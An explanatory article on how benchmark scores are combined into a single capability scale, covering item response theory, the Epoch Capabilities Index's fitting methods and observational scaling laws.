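# Cross-benchmark capability indices: placing language models and benchmarks on one scale

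## Why and how benchmarks are put on a common scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a language model receives a score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. All scores here run from 0 to 1. A cross-benchmark capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model's ability. Its makers arrange the scores in a table, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, and fit a statistical formula to them. Some versions also give each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A prominent example is the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

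### Saturated benchmarks and missing scores

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range of one to three years.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the first- and fifth-best models with the gap that noise could produce. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high saturation, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. This count is uncertain because the measure responds to any bunching at the top, so a benchmark on which the five best models all do equally badly can also count as highly saturated.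 The measure also allows generously for noise, treating a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. When the researchers counted every question in full, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT but, as Ho and colleagues point out, both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Any single benchmark therefore separates models only within a limited range of ability, so comparing models across several years requires more than one.

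Models from different years rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the table filled. They found at most six models that all had scores on the same 13 benchmarks. The gaps aren't random, since popular models tend to have scores on popular benchmarks. Models can have even less overlap in the individual questions they answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) contrasts curated leaderboards, where any two models share nearly all their questions, with deployed settings, where they share almost none.

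### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose four models have taken some of three benchmarks. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.88 | – | – | 0.88 |
| R | – | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| S | – | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The plain average ranks Q first, but Q was tested only on the easy benchmark. The average also ties P with R, although R scored 46 points higher than P on the one benchmark they share. Q and S have no benchmark in common, so they cannot be compared directly.

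Averaging real scores produces the same mistake. In a table of three mathematics benchmarks from Epoch AI, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has only one score, 91% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. GPT-5, at its medium setting, has 87% on a mock competition exam and 25% on FrontierMath, for an average of 56%. The Qwen model has the higher average only because it was scored on easier problems.

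When every model takes the same test, a plain average works well. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, compared plain averages with fitted abilities on one shared dataset and found the same ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.99. Fitting abilities is more useful when models have taken different tests.

### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

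Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models from educational testing that estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess, where puzzles as well as players have ratings. Applied to benchmarks, it assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

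The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In these fits, a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 0.5. Capability is never observed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each definition depends on the other, one solves for all the capabilities and difficulties together, as a set of simultaneous equations.

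The invented table is small enough to solve by hand. If every slope is 1, rearranging the formula gives ln(score/(1 − score)) = C − D, so each score determines the distance between a model and a benchmark.

- On Easy, P's 0.73 becomes 1 and Q's 0.88 becomes 2, so Q is one unit more capable than P.
- On Middle, P's 0.27 becomes −1 and R's 0.73 becomes 1, which puts R two units above P.
- S is one unit above R, on Middle and on Hard alike.

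S is therefore three units above P and two above Q, even though S and Q share no benchmark. The formula uses only differences, so the zero point can be set anywhere. With Easy at difficulty 0, the models are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Middle and Hard have difficulties of 2 and 4. The formula also predicts scores for the empty cells. Q, for example, should score σ(2 − 4), or about 0.12, on Hard.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores together. Such a fit can be vulnerable to a single wrong score. In the example, only the Middle column links R and S to P and Q, so an error in P's score there would make the distance between the two pairs wrong.

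The slope controls how fast the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a capability of 145.4 has an expected score of 50% on both. At a capability of 140, the expected score is 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. At 150, it is 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

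ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength well, but only near its own difficulty. At lower capability levels, the curve is nearly flat, so models at 110 and 120 would both score below 1% by the same formula.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest form of IRT in 1960, in which each question has its own difficulty but all questions share the same slope. Examiners have used IRT to compare students who sat different exams. In *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook that applies these methods to AI, Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove that under Rasch's model the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability in a set of responses. This is why averages and abilities agree on a shared test. If the slopes differ, the number of correct answers loses some of that information.

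### Principal components

The other common way to compress the table is principal component analysis, which does not use difficulties. The first principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of the variation the first one misses, and so on. Keeping only the first one or two gives a "low-rank" summary of the table. Observational scaling laws, the other main approach to predicting benchmark scores across models, start from these components.

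Take the invented table again and fill its gaps with the predictions of the logistic fit. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the first component gives a weight of 0.31 to Easy, 0.77 to Middle and 0.56 to Hard. It puts the four models in the right order and captures 97% of the variation. But the weights do not follow the difficulties. Middle has the largest because its scores are the most spread out. The information about which benchmark is hardest sat mostly in the column averages, and the first step removed those. (The missing 3% is instructive too. These scores come from exactly one ability, but a straight-line summary can't quite follow an S-shaped curve, so a little of the variation spills over into further components.)

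A one-component fit has the same form as the logistic model if the scores are first converted with ln(score/(1 − score)) and each benchmark has its own intercept. A benchmark's difficulty is then minus its intercept divided by its weight. With two components, many different combinations of the two abilities give a score of 50%, so no single number describes the benchmark's difficulty.

Ordinary principal component analysis also needs a table with no missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed small complete blocks of the table and also used algorithms that estimate the missing scores and the components together. Their preferred method recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Such estimates can help someone skip an expensive evaluation, and they don't require deciding which benchmark is harder.

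### Whole benchmarks or single questions

Rasch worked with right or wrong answers to single questions. A question-level fit to language models uses the same kind of data, and its curve gives the probability of a correct answer. A benchmark-level fit uses only each model's average score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose a benchmark-level fit because, for many benchmarks, nobody has published the models' answers to individual questions. They used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

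For a single question, the slope describes how sharply success depends on ability, but for a whole benchmark it mostly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them. Scores rise more gradually when the questions range widely in difficulty.

Averaging has a drawback, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit gives it about twice the weight, even though no model has answered any new questions. A question-level fit would give it the same weight as before.

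Question-level fits are also imperfect. Truong and colleagues fitted Rasch's model to 183 models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. Given one correct and one incorrect answer held out from the fit, it assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted difficulties and slopes to the answers of 102 models on six benchmarks. A single scale for all six gave worse results than a separate scale for each. This is some evidence against the assumption that one ability lies behind every test, at least for tracking models during training, which was their purpose.

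### Difficulty for which models?

At either level, difficulty is estimated from the pattern of successes and failures, without anyone judging how hard the task is. Epoch AI notes that its difficulties are "not set by hand". The estimates also depend on which models are tested. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) calls a question easier "for the evaluated models", and different questions might be easy for a different population of models.

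Questions that are hard for humans are not always hard for language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated question difficulties on six datasets, each from the answers of more than 4,300 models, and compared them with human measures of difficulty such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated moderately with estimated difficulty on GSM8K (0.49) but not on the harder MATH dataset (−0.08). The estimates were still informative about models that weren't used to produce them, since the accuracy of the newer Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

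Truong and Koyejo show that under Rasch's model a comparison between two questions comes out the same whichever test-takers one uses, but this holds only if the model fits the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that in practice the estimates depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are included. They instead rate the content of each task. They wrote 18 rubrics, for demands such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model grade every question against them. A task can then be rated before any model has attempted it, though the rating's accuracy depends on the rubrics and the grader.

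How much trust a fitted difficulty deserves depends on whether it is stable and whether the fit supports extrapolation. A difficulty is stable if it stays roughly the same when someone adds newer models, drops some benchmarks or replaces the logistic curve with another. Extrapolation means using a fit beyond the range of models or scores that produced it, such as using a fit to today's scores to make predictions about benchmarks that today's models mostly fail.

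Both matter most to people who want to rank tasks harder than any yet solved. A forecaster may want to know which of two unsolved benchmarks will be solved first. A researcher may want to test whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues ran that experiment with their fitted difficulties and found that the benefit usually shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Extending the experiment to unsolved problems would require ranking them by difficulty, and there is little evidence to rank them by. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores there lie on the flat bottom of the curve. If every model gets a question wrong, the scores set a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound, so two such questions cannot be ranked.

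## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is computed

Epoch AI first computed the ECI in 2025 by finding the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. In 2026 it replaced this method with a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity. Both versions use the logistic formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is slope.

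Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest workable formula. They assumed that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, but stays at 0% if the benchmark is far too hard for the model and at 100% if it is far too easy. The logistic curve is a smooth version of that shape. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time in the fitted capabilities comes from the scores alone.

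### The original fit

The paper's 1,324 scores filled about a fifth of its table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, an average of roughly seven scores per model. Ho and colleagues had already dropped every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, because a model helps to connect benchmarks only if it has scores on several. Their results stayed very similar when they varied this cut-off.

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts all the scores from the formula. It then adjusts the values to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, and stops when further adjustments no longer reduce it. This usually takes a few seconds.

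The fit also includes a small penalty on large values, known as L2 regularisation, with a strength of 0.1. Epoch AI still uses this older method in its mathematics and software versions of the index, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full expression to minimise:

sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all α² + sum of all D² + sum of all C²).

Here M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. For a table of the paper's size, the divisor M + 2B − 2 is 253. Raising one benchmark's difficulty from 3 to 4 on the paper's scale adds about 0.003 to the total, about as much as missing a single score by five percentage points. The penalty therefore has little effect on a benchmark with many informative scores.

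The penalty matters more when every model scores zero on a benchmark, because the scores alone put no upper bound on the benchmark's difficulty. The penalty keeps the estimated difficulty finite, but the estimate depends heavily on the penalty's strength.

The fitted formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula reproduces the scores it was fitted to, which is easier than predicting new ones.

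### Fixing the zero point and the unit

The size of the scale's units is as arbitrary as its zero point. For a model with a capability of 140 and a benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives an expected score of σ(0.1 × (140 − 120)), or 88%. Multiplying the capability and the difficulty by ten and dividing the slope by ten leaves that score unchanged. The same is true of every score in the table if all the models and benchmarks are rescaled together by any positive factor, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

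Choosing one scale requires fixing two numbers. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 release) has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65.

The public index sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models. An early table from Epoch AI shows that these are the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 149.6.

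This allows approximate conversion between the two scales. The gap of 0.84 between the two models in the paper corresponds to about 20 points on the index, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.67 in the paper, converts to an ECI of about 126.7, which matches the early table. The original GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to about 125, and the table lists 125.7. WinoGrande's difficulty, which is zero on the paper's scale, converts to about 87.

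The choice of anchors does not change the ranking of models or any predicted score, and it does not cap the index. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, somewhat more than the gap between the two anchors.

### Stitching two benchmarks together

The following invented example uses slopes of 0.1, which is a realistic size on the ECI scale. Only model B has taken both benchmarks.

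| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | – | 60% |

With a slope of 0.1 instead of 1, the distance between a model and a benchmark is ten times ln(score/(1 − score)).

- B's 90% on the easy benchmark gives 10 × ln(0.9/0.1), so B is about 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty.
- B's 20% on the hard benchmark gives 10 × ln(0.2/0.8), so B is about 14 points below that benchmark's difficulty.
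- The two difficulties are therefore about 36 points apart.
- A scored 50%, so its capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty.
- C's 60% gives 10 × ln(0.6/0.4), so C is about 4 points above the hard benchmark's difficulty.

C's capability is therefore about 40 points higher than A's, although the two models share no benchmark. The formula predicts that A would score about 3% on the hard benchmark and that C would score about 98% on the easy one.

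The 40-point gap between A and C depends on B's two scores, and an error in one would change the gap more than the same error in the other. If B had scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 90%, the gap would grow to 47 points. If B had scored 25% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, the gap would shrink only to 37. The first change is larger because the curve is flatter near 95%, so the same five percentage points correspond to a larger difference in capability.

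The example also assumes that the slopes are known. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, B would be only 7 points below its difficulty and C only 2 points above it, and the distance from A to C would fall to 31. The four scores in the table are too few to determine the slopes, because there are seven unknowns (three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes) and fixing the zero point and the unit still leaves five. A real fit can estimate the slopes because models of many different strengths have taken each benchmark.

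### What the slope does to the estimates

A benchmark's slope, α, affects how much one can learn from a score. Near a score of 50%, one extra point of capability raises the expected score by about α/4. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but Epoch AI's slopes for them are 0.08 and 0.21, so one extra point of capability adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

If luck raises a model's score by five percentage points, an estimate based only on WeirdML will be about 2.5 ECI points too high, while one based only on ARC-AGI will be about 1 point too high. So if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gives the more precise estimate for a model of about this strength.

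WeirdML separates the strongest current models better than ARC-AGI does. The formula gives a model at 160 an expected score of 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. For a model at 174, it gives 91% and nearly 100%. The expected gap between the two models is about 14 percentage points on WeirdML but only about 4 on ARC-AGI, which noise could easily hide.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark, score/(1 − score), by e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. That factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. It doesn't follow that economic value, or anything else outside the formula, rises linearly with the index.

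### Which benchmarks and scores go in

The index has grown since its launch. The early table drew on 39 benchmarks and 147 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list that comes from the same configuration file as the index itself, the fit now covers 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports values for 264 models. (The figure of 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview* is out of date.)

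| Source of scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI, WeirdML, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Reports by model developers | 14 | GSM8K, MMLU, WinoGrande |

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also keeps some older ones because they extend the range of difficulties, which makes the estimates more precise. Scores must fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena that rate models by head-to-head comparisons.

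The scores vary in quality. Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent settings, but Ho and colleagues warn that outside sources often test different models with different scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools or make several attempts. Some of the difference between two models' scores may come from the scaffolds.

Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Epoch AI responds that its own tests and the independent leaderboards include results whether or not they look good. Most of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old, so selective reporting probably distorts the lower end of the scale most. Independent testing doesn't correct for models trained specifically to do well on a benchmark, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overestimate some models for this reason.

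Before fitting, Epoch AI makes several adjustments to the scores:

- It removes the benefit of guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero. A raw score of 70% becomes 60%.
- It allows for known errors in the benchmark. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum. GPT-5's raw score of 25% in the early table would become about 44%.
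- It combines a model's settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, and takes the highest score on each benchmark. It does this only for models with the same name and release date, so two versions of GPT-4o from different months stay separate.
- It leaves out models from before 2023, because too few scores exist for them.

Epoch AI takes the highest score because it wants the index to measure the upper end of what each model can do, which may be well above what a user gets from a cheap default setting. Taking the highest score also gives some advantage to models with results at many settings, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

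### The Bayesian version

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the method was changed to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models.

The uncertainty estimates in the original paper were fairly arbitrary. To draw an error bar for a model, Ho and colleagues moved its estimated capability away from the best-fit value until the fit was 5% worse. This shows how sensitive the fit is to that value, but it doesn't give the probability that the true capability lies within the bar.

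A Bayesian fit starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The result, called the posterior, is a distribution over all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI computes it in the following steps.

To be included in the index, a model must have at least four adjusted scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An earlier rule, which still appears in parts of Epoch AI's documentation, required four scores of any size. Scores in the middle of the range are the most useful for locating a model. With a slope of 0.1, a score between 0.1 and 0.9 suggests that the model is within about 22 points of the benchmark's difficulty, whereas a score of zero suggests only that it is well below.

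A model that meets the requirement keeps all its scores, including those near 0 and 1. Epoch AI then clips the scores to between 0.001 and 0.999, because the distribution it uses cannot produce exactly 0 or 1. A perfect score therefore enters the fit as 0.999. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results are sensitive to this upper limit.

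Epoch AI sets the priors and fits the model on a raw scale, then converts the results to ECI points.

| Quantity | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C | Uniform between −50 and 50 | None |
| Difficulty D | Uniform between −50 and 50 | Difficulties add up to 0 |
| Slope α | Log-normal with a median of 1 | Slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise σ_b | Log-normal with a median shared by all benchmarks | Between 0 and 0.5 |

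The priors on capability and difficulty are uniform over a very wide range. If a typical slope is around 0.1 on the ECI scale, the range from −50 to 50 covers about 1,000 ECI points. The constraints on difficulties and slopes fix the zero point and the unit during the fit. WinoGrande served this purpose in the paper, but the constraints give no single benchmark a special role.

The priors on slope and noise are hierarchical, so the fit also estimates how much benchmarks typically differ. Epoch AI's starting guess for the spread of slopes implies that about two thirds of them lie between 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical slope, but the data can change this. If a benchmark has many informative scores, they almost entirely determine its slope, but if it has only a few, its estimated slope will be closer to those of the other benchmarks. This prevents a handful of odd scores from producing an implausibly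 steep or flat curve.

**Allowing for noise.** The original fit treated every error alike, so missing a score by five percentage points cost the same on any benchmark and at any level. The Bayesian version gives each benchmark b its own noise level, σ_b. If μ is the expected score from the logistic formula, the standard deviation of the observed score is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)).

The standard deviation equals σ_b when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. Epoch AI's starting guess for a typical σ_b is 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A score 5 points below the prediction is therefore unremarkable when the formula predicts 90%, but when it predicts 99%, the same gap is much more surprising and counts more heavily against the estimates used to make the prediction.

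The distribution with these properties is the beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. Epoch AI writes the observed score as

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²).

The larger k is, the more tightly the scores cluster around μ. A σ_b of 0.1 gives a k of 24, and doubling the noise to 0.2 reduces k to about 5. Noisy benchmarks therefore have less influence on a model's estimated capability. The noise covers everything that makes a score depart from the curve, including luck, differences in scaffolds, and cases where a model is better at one kind of task than its overall capability would suggest.

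No formula gives the posterior directly, so Epoch AI draws samples from it. Each sample is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and sets that better fit the scores and the priors come up more often. Epoch AI normally runs four separate sequences of 1,000 samples each and checks that they agree.

The sampling is difficult because the quantities are strongly correlated. For example, if a benchmark's difficulty and the capabilities of the models that took it rise together, the predicted scores hardly change. Epoch AI therefore does a short trial run to measure these correlations and uses them to make the main run more efficient. Without the trial run, the results would be the same, but each sequence would need about 12,000 samples.

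**Converting to ECI points.** Epoch AI rescales every sample to match the two anchor models. A model's published ECI is the average of its rescaled values across the samples, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. If the formula and the priors are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies inside this interval.

The rescaling puts the anchors at exactly 130 and 150 in every sample, so their scores have no uncertainty. Any uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities becomes part of the other models' intervals instead. For example, if the raw distance between the anchors is 5% smaller in one sample than in another, a model that was 24 points above GPT-5 moves to about 25 points above it.

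Complete samples also allow direct comparisons between models. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of samples in which it has the higher value. This probability can't be calculated from the published intervals. Two models' intervals may overlap widely because both depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties, even when one model is ahead in nearly every sample.

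### Why a model's index can change without new scores

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new results for one model can change the index of another. In the stitching example, suppose a new model, E, takes both benchmarks and scores 90% on the easy one and 40% on the hard one. E's scores imply that the benchmarks' difficulties are 26 points apart, while B's imply 36. The fitted gap will fall between these values, so C's lead over A will drop from 40 points to between 30 and 40, although nobody has tested A or C again.

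New results for an anchor can shift even more values. If GPT-5 does worse than expected on a new benchmark, its index stays at 150 by definition, and the models around it move up instead. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

Values also change when Epoch AI changes which benchmarks it includes or how it processes their scores. The correction for errors in FrontierMath raised every non-zero score on the old version of that benchmark, which makes the benchmark look easier even though no one ran a new test. When a model has results on both the old and corrected versions, Epoch AI now counts only the result on the corrected version.

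OpenAI's o3 shows how large such changes can be. Epoch AI's early table listed it at 144.3 on its high setting and 144.1 on medium. A later table, which has a single entry for o3, lists it at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Both early values fall below that interval. The interval reflects the uncertainty that remains after Epoch AI has chosen a set of scores and a method, so changing either can move a model further than the interval suggests.

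## Observational scaling laws and their tests on stronger models

The ECI summarises models' existing scores. Observational scaling laws start from a similar table, but use a curve fitted to weaker models to predict how well a strong model will do on a harder task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced them as a lower-compute alternative to ordinary scaling laws.

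An ordinary scaling law relates a model's results to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Fitting one requires a family of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and most public families have only three to five members. Pooling families doesn't solve the problem, because the same amount of compute produces very different levels of ability in different families. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B both score 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although Phi-1.5 used about one seventieth of the compute, not counting the compute that generated its synthetic training data. BLOOM used more than four times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scores 31%.

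### Three linked equations

Ruan and colleagues assume that a few capabilities account for a model's scores, and that families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those capabilities. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's capabilities, the assumptions are:

- **Simple benchmarks:** score ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃, where each benchmark has its own weights γ.
- **Compute:** each capability ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν, where each family has its own θ and ν.
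- **Harder task:** score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + β₀), where σ is the logistic curve and each task has its own β values.

The capabilities are the first three principal components of the table of scores on the simple benchmarks. To predict a model's score on a harder task, researchers test it on the simple benchmarks, compute its three components and put them into the logistic curve. They don't need to know its training compute, so the method works for proprietary models such as GPT-4. But they do need its scores on the simple benchmarks, so the model must already exist.

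Within one model family, substituting the compute equation into the equation for the harder task makes the log-odds of success linear in log compute, as in earlier work on ordinary scaling laws. Ruan and colleagues also use the compute equation to put every model on a readable scale. A model's Llama-2-equivalent compute is the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the task.

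### The models and the fit

The main dataset covers 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have had general pretraining but no further training to follow instructions. The eight simple benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming problems). Less than 1% of the scores were missing, so this dataset is far more complete than the one used for the ECI.

The first principal component captures nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together capture about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

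Within each model family checked, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect line). The second and third components follow compute less closely. Kearns (2025) criticizes the first component's strong link with scale in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the extracted capability is mostly a proxy for model size.

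### Held-out tests

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues split the models by training compute, with the cutoff at that of Llama 2 7B, 8.4 × 10²² operations. They fitted everything, including the principal components, to the 47 models at or below the cutoff and then predicted the scores of the 30 above it. They compared the mean squared error of these predictions with that of two baselines, one using training compute alone and the other using the number of parameters.

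Earlier researchers had called some abilities emergent because small models seemed to lack them entirely and large ones suddenly had them. Ruan and colleagues used four such tasks from BIG-Bench. Many models under the usual cutoff were already nearly perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, which would have made prediction trivial, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K from the simple benchmarks for these tasks.

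The components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than either baseline on all four tasks. With more models on the plot, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The published formulas give the compute at which a Llama 2 model would reach a score of 50%:

| Task | Most training compute of any fitted model | Llama-2-equivalent compute for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
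| Questions in Persian | 8.4 × 10²² | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |

For a Llama 2 model, the halfway point was between 2 and 51 times the cutoff. A more efficient model family would reach that point with less compute.

The result holds for more than one cutoff. Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff to hold out between 5% and 60% of the models, and also tried cutoffs based on accuracy. Predictions from three components had much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in seven of the eight comparisons. The predictions were weaker on an extra task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the real scores did not follow the predicted curve exactly.

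The fitted weights are less believable than the predictions. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, by far the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. According to the formula, if a model gained five points on XWinograd and nothing else changed, its odds of subtracting correctly would rise more than fivefold, which no one would expect. Because the benchmarks are strongly correlated, a formula with implausible weights can still predict well as long as new models show the same correlations as the old ones. It could fail badly for a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

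The second test used two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, whose tasks require a model to take a series of actions. It covered 27 instruction-tuned models, though not all of them had scores on both benchmarks. Developers had not published the compute of the strongest models, so Ruan and colleagues split the models by performance rather than by compute. They held out the top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. They describe the remaining models as below GPT-3.5, and the held-out models scored more than ten percentage points higher.

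The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 came close to their real scores. However, the test had no compute baseline for comparison and held out too few models to show how often such predictions would succeed. When Ruan and colleagues instead held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the curve followed the trend but somewhat underestimated the strongest models. HumanEval had the largest weight on both collections, which makes sense for agents that work largely through code.

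Other evidence on agents is mixed. *APTBench* (2025) compares scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with scores on four agent benchmarks, including the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations are weak and negative. Saturation may explain part of this, because models good enough to repair software differ little on grade-school mathematics. Even so, the choice of simple benchmarks matters. *PACE* (2026) looks for individual non-agentic questions that could serve as a proxy for agent benchmarks, on the grounds that both kinds of test draw on skills such as planning and code generation.

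**Chain-of-thought and self-consistency.** The third test asked whether weak models reveal how much a prompting technique will help strong ones. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning, five in this case, and takes the most common answer. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve to GSM8K scores for each method, with the usual cutoff and with GSM8K removed from the simple benchmarks. These are the scores that their formulas give at two levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute:

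| Prompting method | At Llama 2 7B's compute | At Llama 2 70B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Worked answers only | 6% | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

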